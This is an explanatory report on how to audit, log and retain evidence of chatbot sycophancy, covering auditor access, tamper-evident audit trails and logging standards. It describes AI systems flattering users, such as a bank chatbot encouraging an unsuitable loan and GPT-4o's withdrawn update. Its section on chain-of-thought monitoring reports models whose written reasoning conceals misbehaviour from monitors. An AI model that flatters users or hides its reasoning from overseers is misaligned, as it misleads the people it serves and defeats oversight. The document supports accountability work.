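Providers can't rely on users to report sycophancy, because the people it affects often like it. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with Claude's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This doesn't establish that users preferred the distorting replies, since each rating applied to a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more honest answer.

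The ratings were also above average when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief. They were well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice against their own values, often by sending a message it wrote, which they then regretted. Complaints can therefore reveal harm that users recognise, such as an embarrassing message to a former partner, but are much less likely to reveal a delusion.

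Complaints and ratings also come from an unrepresentative group that can change over time. Between late 2024 and late 2025, the share of rated Claude conversations with moderate or severe potential increased, with a sharp rise around June 2025. New models had come out shortly before, but Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the models had changed, users had become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people had started giving ratings. They had to use rated conversations because Anthropic keeps unrated ones for a shorter time. If the company had kept a small random sample of conversations from each month, they could have avoided the uncertainty about who was giving ratings.

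In a random sample, every conversation has the same chance of selection, regardless of how the user reacted. Random sampling works well for common failures. If the true rate is 9%, as in Anthropic's guidance conversations, a sample of 1,000 will usually give an estimate within 2 percentage points. At a rate of 0.1%, however, people would have to read about 3,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure.

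*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* describes a compromise in which suspicious items are more likely to be selected and the calculation corrects for this. In the invented example, the provider might select one in ten of the flagged conversations and one in a thousand of the others. Its staff would read about 2,080 conversations and find around 90 failures among the flagged ones. Counting each of these as ten gives the correct total of 900. A failure among the unflagged conversations would count as a thousand, but most samples would contain none, so the provider would still know little about the 100 that the classifier had missed. It needs other evidence for these, such as complaints or artificial conversations with known failures.

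### What a rate cannot establish about one person

Suppose the bank in the mortgage case reports that its chatbot is sycophantic in 2% of conversations. Neither the bank nor the customer who got bad advice can use this figure to prove whether her conversation was sycophantic. The 2% is an average over many kinds of conversation, including questions about opening hours, whereas she had told the chatbot how badly she wanted the house.

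A classifier's label on her own conversation would be only slightly better evidence. Graders can be fairly reliable on average and still poor on individual replies. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared human and automated ratings of 300 replies on five traits. Agreement was weakest on deference, the trait closest to sycophancy, where the correlation was 0.14. Across all the traits, agreement improved substantially when the researchers averaged the ratings for each model. An expert in the customer's case should therefore read the transcript and replay it, whatever the label.

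The expert may not be able to find the transcript if the bank kept only summaries like Clio's. Clio leaves out names, avoids verbatim quotations and discards small clusters, so an unusual case may not appear in the results. These protections are sensible for research, but they make the output almost useless as a record of what happened to one person.

Most of these studies also treat each conversation separately. Sharma and colleagues could not follow users from one conversation to the next, and usually couldn't see what users did afterwards. They found signs that users had adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, but think the true rate is probably higher because many people would never return to tell the chatbot what had happened.

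Rates are more useful as evidence of what a provider knew. When Anthropic published its guidance study on 30 April 2026, it knew that its classifier had found sycophancy in a quarter of conversations about relationships. Someone who received flattering relationship advice from the same models in May would still have to prove what Claude wrote to them, but Anthropic could hardly say that it had not foreseen the problem.

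## What auditors and reviewers say they need

Anthropic chose to publish how often Claude flattered people about their relationships, and outsiders would not otherwise know the rate. AI auditors usually have to work with whatever a company releases, and two research projects have asked them what else they need.

*Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 35 audit practitioners from 24 organisations, including technology companies, government agencies, universities and newsrooms. The practitioners said that companies often did not disclose, or only partly disclosed, where their data came from, which model version they had used and why they had designed the system as they did. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update has similar gaps.

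Ojewale, Steed and colleagues also catalogued 390 audit tools. Nearly half dealt with standards, such as checklists or statements of principle, and about 120 measured how well a system performed. Only about a dozen gave auditors controlled access to a company's models or data, and for-profit firms had built three quarters of those. Only two tools helped auditors communicate their results.

Auditors need an explanation of the data as well as access to it. One government auditor estimated that 90% of the work was finding out what the tables and columns meant and which of them it made sense to combine. A log of sycophancy labels would need a similar explanation, because a reviewer can't interpret a column headed "flag" without knowing which classifier filled it and at what threshold.

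Some practitioners distrusted official access altogether. They often had to tell the company in advance what they planned to investigate, which gave it a chance to prepare. One journalist said inside access "can actually be a trap" and preferred to study a system's outputs from outside. Studying outputs works for search results and advertisements, which outsiders can collect, but much less well for chatbots. Belli (2026), in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, points out that only the user and the company can see a conversation. Outsiders therefore depend on donated transcripts, like those from the 19 users in the study of delusional spirals.

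The interviews provide good evidence about auditing in general but little about sycophancy. The researchers recruited largely through their own contacts, held 22 of their 27 interviews in North America, and finished collecting tools in September 2023.

The US standards agency NIST has since covered chatbots more directly in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, for which Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Participants asked how to monitor "dark design patterns" such as sycophancy, but the report doesn't give a method. They also complained that logs were scattered across separate systems. One participant warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy, so survey responses, like complaints, come mostly from unhappy users.

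### Levels of access

Researchers commonly distinguish three levels of access, including *black-box* and *white-box*. With black-box access, a reviewer can send prompts and read the replies. White-box access includes the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and may include the training records.

*Grey-box* access has no settled meaning. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, use the term for access to logs, system prompts and retrieved documents, but not to the model's internals. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses it for limited access to those internals and the ability to train the model further. An auditor with the second kind could measure how a user's opinion affects the model's calculations without seeing a real conversation or a release decision. A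 contract that promises grey-box access should therefore list the records it covers.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the levels with an invented case in which a financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The provider traces this to corrupted training examples and reports high confidence. The firm rules out one retrieved document as the sole cause and reports medium confidence. The regulator has only transcripts and version names, and the provider has already updated the model, so the regulator can report only low confidence.

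The paper is rather generous in giving the provider high confidence, since it also warns that methods for tracing behaviour to training data are often approximate and hard for others to reproduce. In a sycophancy case, the provider would also be judging its own training. The paper sensibly includes the possibility that a model working normally caused the harm without any attack. Sycophancy usually fits that description, so an investigator who looks only for tampering will probably find nothing.

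In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues grade audits on four levels, according to how far readers can rely on them. At the first level, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. At the second, they spend months examining direct evidence and check that the model they tested is the one in use, which can expose selective reporting and gaps between policy and practice. The top two levels are meant to catch deliberate concealment, but Brundage and colleagues consider neither feasible yet.

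A first-level audit of the GPT-4o launch could have found that OpenAI's release process had no sycophancy test. A second-level audit could have compared the testers' notes with the company's summary that the model felt "slightly off". Neither check would have required the model's weights. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to see incident reports, meeting notes and decision logs, and to interview staff.

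Training records can matter just as much. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and the team without them failed.

### Georgetown's questions as requests for records

In August 2025, the former US government technologists at Georgetown published questions about sycophancy for policymakers and others to ask AI companies (Georgetown Law, *AI Sycophancy*, 2025). The table groups some of these questions by the record involved and adds the documents that could contain the answers.

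| Record | What Georgetown Law asks | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Product decisions | Who approved updates? Did executives' pay depend on user growth or daily messages? Did A/B tests measure whether sycophancy keeps users? | Release files, pay criteria, complete A/B results |
| Training data | Has the company checked for examples that reward agreement or flattery? How does it separate accuracy from user satisfaction? | Samples of preference data, the method of any check, reward weights |
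| User data | What does it collect about agreement or sentiment? Who receives it, and for what purpose? | A list of data fields with their uses and recipients |
| Memory | Does accumulated memory increase harmful agreement? Did revenue influence its design? | Tests with memory on and off, design papers |
| Conversation length | Do longer sessions or persistent histories produce more extreme replies? | Failure rates by number of turns |
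| Complaints | How many users complained about sycophancy, and what did the company do? Could they complain easily? | The original complaints and replies, tests of the complaint form |

The question about the complaint form is a good one, because a low number of complaints may only mean that users couldn't find it.

Many of the questions are about whether a company has done something, so a truthful "no" could end the inquiry. If a company has never compared conversations with and without memory, a reviewer needs the means to make the comparison. The list also includes no request for system prompts, exact model versions or preserved copies of old models, so a reviewer couldn't replay a conversation even if the company answered every question fully. These omissions are reasonable in an inquiry into a company's general conduct, but they are a serious gap when reviewing an individual case.

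### Three reviewers

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that no single party can see everything. Internal teams know the technology best, while outside researchers and users often notice behaviour that did not appear in testing. Not every reviewer needs the same records. This comparison gives a reasonable minimum set of records for a suspected case of sycophancy.

| | Internal investigator | Outside auditor | Regulator |
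|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What caused this reply, and what will stop it happening again? | Are the company's claims true, and did it follow its own rules? | Did the company know of the risk, who accepted it, and who was affected? |
| Minimum records | The model's full input and reply; exact versions and settings; recent changes; related complaints | All sycophancy tests, including bad results; grader instructions and human labels; release decisions and objections; a random sample of conversations | Dated decisions with names; complaints and responses; number of users on each version; the complainants' conversations; any full audit report |
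| May be withheld or redacted | Users' names and contact details; unrelated conversations | Users' identities; weights, unless a test needs them; secret methods, if the auditor can inspect them on site | Weights and most training text; identities of users not involved in the case |

An internal investigator's main difficulty may be the company's privacy rules, such as those that limited Anthropic's engineers when they investigated bugs in 2025. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) treats access to sensitive information as one of four main design choices for internal auditors.

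Investigators may also need to know what people did with the replies. Ojewale and colleagues describe a second hypothetical case, in which an AI assistant drafts doctors' notes and patients with abnormal test results get late follow-up. The hospital needs to know how often doctors accepted the drafts with few changes. In the mortgage case, the bank would want to know how many customers applied after its chatbot encouraged them.

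An outside auditor must also find out whether the records are complete. One simple check is to collect complaints directly from users and look for them in the company's file. If the company has lost or left out 20% of all complaints, the chance that 20 randomly chosen ones are all there is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. This works only if the complaints the auditor collects are no more likely than others to be in the file. Famous cases would be a poor choice because the company is likely to have kept them.

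The regulator does not need the weights but may need the provider to preserve the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise outside investigators to request disclosure early, before an update makes the behaviour impossible to reproduce. The regulator's copy of the file should name the people who approved a release, even if the public version omits them.

Redaction needs special care in sycophancy cases because personal details are often the evidence. Removing the mortgage customer's remark about badly wanting the house would protect her privacy a little, but it would also make the chatbot's advice look like an ordinary recommendation. It is better to replace her name with a code, keep the remark, and note any other details removed and why.

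### Written reasoning and internal activity

According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitoring a model's written reasoning, or *chain of thought*, could catch misbehaviour far more effectively than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. In the *SPINE* conversation about traffic lights, for example, only the reasoning showed that DeepSeek still had the correct answer when it gave in.

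If a trace mentions keeping the user happy, sycophancy is a plausible but unproven explanation for the answer. Sycophancy is still possible if the trace never mentions the user's wishes, because they could have influenced the answer without appearing in the text.

This last problem is likely to get worse. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI studied two abilities that could make written reasoning less informative. The first, solving problems without writing down the steps, improved as models got better at predicting text and with some changes to their architecture. The second, controlling what the written reasoning contains, can increase with reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data. The researchers call these imperfect proxies, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to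 monitor through their reasoning. OpenAI has already measured a decline in one released model, Astra. Its system card, quoted in the LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did.

Reviewers should therefore be careful when comparing traces from different models. Suppose an old model's reasoning mentions the user's wishes in 60% of its flattering replies, and its successor's does so in 20%. The new model may be less influenced by those wishes, or it may just write less about them. Replaying the conversations with the wishes removed can help to tell which. If this changes the new model's answers as much as it changed the old one's, the new model is just as influenced and only writes about it less. Providers should also keep their own tests of how revealing each model's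 reasoning is. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes five indicators, one for each condition that monitoring requires.

Deployers often can't store the full reasoning because they never receive it. As of May 2026, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI gave its customers only summaries. Anthropic offered the full text or a summary, but some of its models, including Fable, left the reasoning out by default. A log should show whether it contains the full reasoning, a summary or neither, because a model also writes the summary and may omit a sentence the auditor needs.

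A model's *internal activity*, the numbers it computes while processing text, is a more direct record but much harder to read. Anthropic has trained Claude to translate this activity into ordinary language. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in the company's *Interpretability team priorities update* that such translation was proving workable and that Anthropic already used monitors based on it, but that these tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.

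A translated reading such as "the user wants reassurance" would be a useful lead. Even if accurate, it would not prove sycophancy, because a tactful and honest reply also requires recognising that the user wants reassurance. The reviewer would still need a replay to find out whether recognising this need changed the answer.

Routinely storing a model's internal activity would take a lot of space. A model with 80 layers that each produce 8,192 numbers per token, at two bytes per number, generates about 1.3 megabytes per token, or 1.3 gigabytes for a 1,000-token exchange whose text takes up only a few kilobytes. A provider that has kept the weights and the exact text, including any hidden reasoning, can recompute almost the same numbers by running the text through the model again. It therefore makes more sense to keep the weights and text, along with any alerts that monitors raised at the time.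 The written reasoning takes little space and is worth keeping with the reply, under the same privacy protection, since it may contain guesses about the user's state of mind.

### Companies' objections and auditors' replies

Privacy is the strongest objection. Participants and papers in the NIST study warned that times and details of activity can identify users even without names, and that companies may not legally be able to share some logs without consent. Brundage and colleagues reply that auditors can work on company premises or on monitored devices, with penalties for leaks. A complainant can consent to the use of her own conversation, but not to the use of other customers' conversations, which a reviewer needs for comparison. For those, the company can run the auditor's questions through a tool such as Anthropic Insights, and the auditor can read a small random sample on site to check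 the results.

Companies sometimes use privacy as a pretext for blocking outside research. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its political advertising with data donated by users. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues recount that Facebook suggested a privacy agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission required this, and backed away from that claim only when the commission called it inaccurate.

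Brundage and colleagues accept that companies have real trade secrets, but note that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors and potential buyers. They suggest giving the full audit report to the board and sometimes to regulators, and publishing a redacted version. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as in financial auditing. In sycophancy cases, trade secrecy also justifies withholding less than companies may claim. Reward weights could help a competitor, but a tester's note that a model "agrees with everything" would mainly embarrass the company or help someone suing it. One NIST participant observed that some organisations have an incentive to hide "socially useful, but personally disfavorable information".

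Cost is a reasonable objection for smaller organisations. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a first-level audit of a leading AI developer would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a second-level audit $1 million or more. Some of the co-authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, and so have an interest in more auditing. The largest developers could easily afford these audits, but a bank might pay more for one than it did for its mortgage chatbot. The bank would do better to keep good records and pay for a narrow review when it receives a serious complaint.

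Companies can also offer access voluntarily, which lets them choose terms that suit their systems. Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine learning ethics team, thinks the history of social media shows why researchers shouldn't rely on voluntary access. Platforms began opening internal data to researchers in the late 2010s. Twitter ended free access for academics in 2023 and started charging up to tens of thousands of dollars a month, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, which researchers used to study Facebook and Instagram. Belli prefers a legal right of access, like the one researchers have to platform data in the European Union. One journalist interviewed by Ojewale, Steed and colleagues was sceptical even of that, because platforms required to provide access had always found ways to make it useless. Anthropic's research tool and OpenAI's assessments by outside organisations are both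 pilots, so researchers who rely on them should save their methods and results while they have access.

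## How an audit trail is built: events, fields and protection against tampering

Companies often have many of the records that auditors ask for, but they keep them in separate systems where staff can edit or delete them. In January 2026, Ojewale and colleagues published a design that would combine these records in one protected audit trail. The design covers a model's whole life, from the choice of training data to the handling of incidents, and works as a layer on top of the tools a company already uses.

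### Capture, store and use

The design has three layers. The *capture* layer consists mainly of small programs called emitters, which add a record to the trail whenever something relevant happens. During training, they record the start and end of each run, the versions of the code and data, and the test results. During deployment, they record when a model version goes live, when the group of users with access changes, and when someone edits the prompt template or the sampling settings. Once the model is in service, they record requests and replies, safety filter activations, and the opening and closing of incidents.

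Emitters can't record why people made a decision, so staff write three further types of event. An *approval* authorises something, such as using a dataset or launching a model version. A *risk waiver* permits a departure from a standard control, for a limited time or within a limited scope. An *attestation* is a formal statement, for example that testing is complete. Each event records the person responsible, the reasons, any conditions, and references to supporting documents such as test reports.

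OpenAI's decision to launch HH, the version of GPT-4o that it later withdrew, would fit this scheme fairly well. The approver could have written a waiver that described the testers' doubts and set a date for reviewing them. Ojewale and colleagues also want the trail to record where human feedback came from and which reward models and training runs used it, so a reviewer could have identified the versions trained on thumbs-up votes. But none of the three event types is meant for a tester's objection. If the approver had left the doubts out of the stated reasons, the trail would have contained only an approval. A company worried about sycophancy should add an *objection* event, which testers can write without the approver's consent.

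The *store* layer keeps the events in an append-only log, to which software can add records but in which it cannot change or remove them. Every record has the same core fields:

- an event number, the time and the type of event
- the system and the person or program that acted
- identifiers for the model, the dataset and the deployment
- free-form details
- a digital fingerprint of this record and of the one before it
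- optionally, a digital signature

An industry or company can add its own rules in a *profile*. Ojewale and colleagues give the example of a profile that requires an approval before any deployment. The bank in the mortgage case could also require a sycophancy test result and a written answer to every objection.

The shared identifiers let a reviewer join records from several organisations. If the provider of the bank's model won't share its internal records, it can publish a signed reference to one, with a few harmless details such as the model version. The bank's auditor can then check the link between the two trails without reading the provider's confidential records.

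In the *use* layer, auditors check that nobody has tampered with the records, filter them by model or deployment to reconstruct a timeline, and compare approved versions. They can also export part of the trail as evidence. The company can log each export as a new event to record who examined what.

Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source version, a Python library called llm-audit-trail. It connects to common software for training models and running web services, and staff enter approvals, waivers and attestations through a command-line program. The library writes all events to one text file. A checking function reads the file and reports how many records it examined and where it found the first mismatch.

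The library is good evidence that a company could collect such records without rewriting its systems. However, Ojewale and colleagues applied the design only on paper, to bank and hospital cases they invented. They don't report how much the library slows a system down, or whether its records have ever helped an investigator reach a correct conclusion. They suggest field experiments as future work.

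The library is also unsuitable for investigating sycophancy as it stands. Its component for live services saves fingerprints of each request and reply, the response time, and at most a short preview of the text. Ojewale and colleagues recommend keeping metadata rather than raw text, for privacy reasons, and suggest linking the trail to fuller logs with stricter access controls. Those fuller logs contain the main evidence of sycophancy, whereas they are a useful extra when investigating most technical faults.

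### A hash chain with three records

A *hash function* turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. The library uses SHA-256, a standard hash function whose fingerprints are always 256 bits long. Changing one letter of the text produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. The library calculates each record's fingerprint from the record's content and the previous record's fingerprint, which links the records into a *hash chain*.

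A much simpler function shows how the chain works. It gives each letter its position in the alphabet (A = 1, B = 2 and so on), adds up these numbers for the whole record, and adds twice the previous fingerprint. In this example, the bank tests a new prompt template, the tester refuses to approve it, and the bank launches it anyway.

| Record | Content | Sum of letters | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
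|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TESTED | 73 | 0 | 73 |
| 2 | REFUSED | 78 | 73 | 2 × 73 + 78 = 224 |
| 3 | LAUNCHED | 68 | 224 | 2 × 224 + 68 = 516 |

After a customer complains, a manager changes REFUSED to APPROVED. The letters of the new word add up to 97, so an auditor who repeats the calculation gets 2 × 73 + 97 = 243, which doesn't match the stored 224. The manager could overwrite 224 with 243, but record 3 still contains 224 as the previous fingerprint. To hide the change, the manager would also have to recalculate the fingerprint in every later record.

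This simple function is easy to defeat. The letters of VALIDATED also add up to 78, so the manager could have substituted that word without changing any fingerprint. With SHA-256, finding such a substitute is not feasible.

### What the chain alone does not reveal

If the manager deletes record 3, the first two records still match. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain can confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the trail, but it can rule out truncation only if the auditor knows from another source how many records there should be or what the last fingerprint was. This is a serious gap in practice because the newest records are often about the incident under investigation.

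Someone who controls the whole log can rewrite it. The manager could change record 2 and recalculate the chain as 73, 243 and 554, so that every record matches the next. A computer can do the same for a million short records in seconds. The chain also doesn't help if the tester raised her objection over lunch and nobody wrote it down, or if the approver gave a false reason at the time.

*Digital signatures* make some of these changes harder. The tester signs her record with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A manager who changed her word to APPROVED could recalculate the fingerprints but could not produce her signature on the new version. He could still delete her record and recalculate the remaining fingerprints without being caught, unless the auditor knew to expect a tester's signature. Signatures also give little protection against the bank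 itself if its IT department holds everyone's secret keys.

*Outside time-stamping* protects against deletion and rewriting. At regular intervals the bank sends the latest fingerprint to an independent service, which returns a signed receipt with the time. The service receives only the fingerprint, so it learns nothing about customers. If the bank had obtained a receipt for 516 on the evening of the launch, the shortened chain, which ends in 224, and the rewritten one, which ends in 554, would both conflict with it.

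New records are unprotected until the next receipt, so hourly stamping leaves a gap of up to an hour. The bank should send copies of the receipts directly to an auditor or have the service publish them, because if only the bank keeps them, it can delete the newest receipts along with the newest records. A receipt proves only that a record existed by a certain time. An explanation that the bank wrote in July but dated March would have no receipt from before July, which should make a reviewer suspicious.

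Missing events require a different check. A reviewer can compare the trail with records that other people or systems created independently, such as testers' notes or the provider's bills, which indicate how many requests the bank's chatbot sent. If a profile requires an approval before every launch, the reviewer would also be able to spot a launch without one.

In the two best documented cases, HH and Allan Brooks, the known problems were missing tests and unconnected records, and no public evidence suggests that anyone altered a log. A company with a limited budget should therefore start by recording objections and saving the full input to each reply. Outside time-stamping is cheap enough to add soon afterwards, and it becomes valuable when a dispute reaches people who have no reason to trust the company.

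### A worked record for the mortgage case

Suppose the bank's new prompt template, number 14, tells the chatbot to be warm and encouraging. On 2 March a tester logs an objection: "It cheers people on once they say they love a house." The next day the head of digital services approves the launch, with a waiver that requires staff to review 100 conversations by 3 April. The customer talks to the chatbot on 17 March. On 6 July a loan officer passes on the customer's complaint that the loan did not suit her income.

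The table shows a record for this incident. "Always" means the bank writes the field to the trail for every reply. "When flagged" means the bank adds the field after a person or a classifier flags a possible problem. "Reference" means the trail contains only an identifier and a fingerprint, while the text is in a separate store with stricter access.

| Field | Entry in the mortgage case | How the bank keeps it |
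|---|---|---|
| Conversation, reply and time | Conversation 8841, reply 6, 17 March, 14:02 | Always |
| Exact model version | The provider's version of 4 February | Always |
| Sampling settings and length limit | Temperature 0.7, at most 600 tokens | Always |
| System prompt | Template 14 | Reference |
| Full input and reply, with memory and retrieved documents | Item 8841-6 in the content store | Reference |
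| Launch decision | Objection of 2 March; approval and waiver of 3 March | Reference |
| Source of the flag | Loan officer's report, 6 July; no classifier flag | When flagged |
| Replay method and result | Loan recommended in 150 of 200 runs with her wish for the house and 90 of 200 without it | When flagged |
| Reviewer's judgement | Sycophantic; reviewer's name, definition used, reasons, any disagreement | When flagged |
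| Remedy | Template 13 restored on 15 July; customers who received a recommendation under template 14 contacted | When flagged |
| Test of the remedy | With template 13, loan recommended in 98 of 200 runs with her wish and 92 of 200 without it | When flagged |

The bank has to save the full input of every conversation before anyone raises a concern. No classifier flagged this conversation, and the complaint arrived 111 days later. If the bank had saved text only for flagged conversations, it would have had nothing to replay. It can wait until there is a complaint to record the replay result, the judgement and the remedy.

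The link to the launch decision leads the reviewer to the tester's warning, which described the same behaviour two weeks before the customer encountered it. It also leads to the waiver, which was conditional on a review of 100 conversations. The trail contains no record of such a review in March or April. The staff may have done it without logging it, but the bank now knows to ask them.

The trail also records that template 13 was the previous version, so the bank can test whether the change to template 14 caused the problem. With template 14, mentioning the wish raised the recommendation rate by 0.30. Restoring template 13 reduced that increase to 0.03 (98/200 − 92/200). The difference is 0.27, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.14 to 0.40, so template 14 almost certainly made the chatbot more sycophantic in this conversation. To find out whether this holds for other customers, the bank would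 have to repeat the test on more conversations.

The reviewer's judgement should be specific. "Sycophancy confirmed" could mean that the reply was flattering, that the customer's wish influenced it, or that it harmed her. Here the replay supports the conclusion that her wish made a recommendation more likely. It doesn't establish that the loan was unsuitable, which depends on her finances, or that she would have turned it down if the chatbot had been neutral.

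The conversation's fingerprint only lets an auditor check whether a transcript matches the text that the bank logged. It doesn't capture meaning, and two flattering replies that differ by one comma have unrelated fingerprints. Nobody can search fingerprints for flattery or turn them back into conversations. Once the auditor has confirmed that the transcript is authentic, someone still has to read it and replay the conversation.

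### Deleting conversations from an unalterable log

Many privacy laws give people a right to have their personal data deleted, subject to exceptions. If the bank had put the customer's whole conversation in the chain and then removed it, the fingerprints would no longer match. An auditor could not tell this lawful deletion from tampering.

The simplest answer is to keep the text in a separate store, as in the worked record. The bank can then delete the text and leave the reference and the fingerprint in the trail, so the chain still matches. It should also log the deletion as an event, with the date, the reason and the person who authorised it.

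A fingerprint can still leak information if the original text is easy to guess. Suppose the bank had made a separate fingerprint of the customer's annual income in whole dollars. Within seconds, anyone with access to the trail could calculate the fingerprint of every amount up to a million dollars and see which one matched. The bank can prevent this by adding a long random number to the text before calculating the fingerprint, and deleting that number when it deletes the text. The remaining fields may also identify her, particularly the exact time and the reviewer's notes, so staff should keep personal details out of the trail wherever they can.

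*Redaction* removes only part of the text, such as her name and address. But the redacted version has a different fingerprint, so an auditor can't check it against the original entry. One solution is to calculate a separate fingerprint for each message, with its own random number, and put the list of fingerprints in the chain. The bank can remove one message and the auditor can still verify the others. This works less well when a name and important evidence are in the same message. The bank then has to save the edited message as a new record, with an explanation of what it removed and why.

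The bank can also encrypt each customer's conversations with a separate key and *destroy the encryption key* when it has to delete the conversations. This makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once, including copies in backups that would be difficult to edit. The method fails if someone has kept a copy of the key or an unencrypted export, and the text could become readable again if someone broke the encryption. A sensible arrangement would combine separate storage with a key for each customer, and redact copies that go to outside reviewers.

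None of these methods preserves the evidence. After deletion, the trail can still show that a conversation took place, which model and template the bank used, and what a reviewer concluded, but nobody can check that conclusion by replaying the conversation. If a customer with an open complaint asks for deletion, the bank should first explain this to her and offer her a complete copy. If the copy includes the random number, she can later prove that her text matches the fingerprint in the trail, even after the bank has deleted its own copy.

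### OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI

A company can take some of its field names from OpenTelemetry, an established standard for monitoring all kinds of software, which has conventions for generative AI. The software developer Holloran (2026), in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*, reported on 4 December that these conventions now have their own repository and that everything in it is still marked "Development". Field names can therefore change. The provider field, for example, used to be called "gen_ai.system" and is now "gen_ai.provider.name". A company that keeps logs for years should record which version of the conventions it used, or a later search could miss older entries.

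Several fields in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* would be useful for a sycophancy investigation. The conventions distinguish the model the software requested from the model that answered. In their examples, the software requests "gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613" answers. This could reveal a change of version behind a general product name if the provider reports the exact version. If a company chooses to log the messages, they must be in the order the model received them.

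The format can also record behavioural failures, in an event for evaluation results. The event requires the name of the evaluation and can include a score, a label such as "pass" or "fail", and an explanation. A bank could name its evaluation "sycophancy" and attach a failing score to the chatbot's reply to the customer. The same score can mean different things in different systems, so OpenTelemetry asks developers to document the possible labels.

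This event is suitable for recording a classifier's verdict but not a whole investigation. OpenTelemetry's official attribute list, *Gen AI*, has no dedicated fields for the grader's version, the definition of sycophancy, a human reviewer, a launch approval or a remedy. It also requires only an identifier and a relevance score for each retrieved document, so if the document later changes, a reviewer may be unable to reconstruct what the model read.

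A bigger obstacle is that the default settings leave out prompts and replies. Holloran considers these defaults reasonable because messages contain personal data, can exceed the size limits of monitoring systems, and may end up with a vendor whose access controls are weaker than the company's own. Even when a company turns on message logging, the format allows the software to shorten or filter messages, which could make an accurate replay impossible.

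Monitoring systems also commonly keep only a sample of their records. According to Holloran, the sampling software uses details available at the start of the request, such as the operation's name and the provider. It can therefore discard a conversation before the model has written a flattering reply. An audit trail needs its own complete feed of records rather than the sample that engineers use to monitor speed and cost.

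### ISO/IEC 24970 and its European companion

The main international standard in preparation is ISO/IEC 24970, on logging in AI systems. National standards bodies voted on a draft between 18 November 2025 and 10 February 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025). *Two standards, one architecture* (Leon Smith, 2026) reported on 5 June that the standard was still at the final draft stage. Undated catalogue entries from StandICT.eu (*Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*) and the German standards body DIN (*Artificial intelligence*) also list a final draft. ISO and IEC may have published the standard since June.

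A related European standard, prEN 18229-1, is at an earlier stage. The European standards bodies sent the draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), to their members for comment in May 2026. Leon Smith explains that the international standard provides the technical specification, while the European one relates it to the logging requirements of the EU's AI Act.

The draft of ISO/IEC 24970 has no specific place for sycophancy, judging by its table of contents in DIN's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2025). The contents list events that should trigger a log entry, including software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, and users' requests and their results. Under automated monitoring, they also list unwanted bias, inputs outside the system's intended domain, and model drift, which usually means a gradual decline in a model's performance as conditions change. A company could try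 to log sycophancy as unwanted bias, but in AI standards that term usually refers to unfair treatment of people or groups. A sudden change in personality after an update, as with HH, is not drift in the usual sense either.

Most of the information the draft requires is also about technical faults. The German engineering association's summary, VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), lists error codes, severity levels, retries, fallback mechanisms and recovery steps, none of which a flattering reply would produce. The draft does cover interventions by human overseers, so a reviewer's decision to withdraw a prompt template could trigger an entry. Its section on detecting anomalies in the logging software could also help to reveal missing records.

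Companies can log more than the draft requires. VDE notes that the draft doesn't impose a fixed schema and includes a sample data structure that companies can adapt. StandICT.eu says the standard is designed for use with a risk management system, and the European draft requires companies to use risk management to identify the events they should log. A bank that lists sycophancy as a risk would therefore have good reason to define log events for it. Without ever considering that risk, a bank could probably follow both drafts and still have no record of why its chatbot encouraged the customer to take the loan.

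## How long to keep records: legal minimums, company policies and privacy

A bank can't use a log to investigate a complaint if it has already deleted the log. In the mortgage case, the customer complained 111 days after the conversation, so a bank that deleted its logs after 90 days could not have replayed it. But the longer the bank keeps conversations, the more of them a thief can steal or a creditor can sell. The law gives companies less guidance on how long to keep logs than they might expect.

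### The AI Act's retention periods

The EU's AI Act applies its record-keeping rules to "high-risk" systems, a category that depends mainly on what a system is for. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act's text as amended by Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026.

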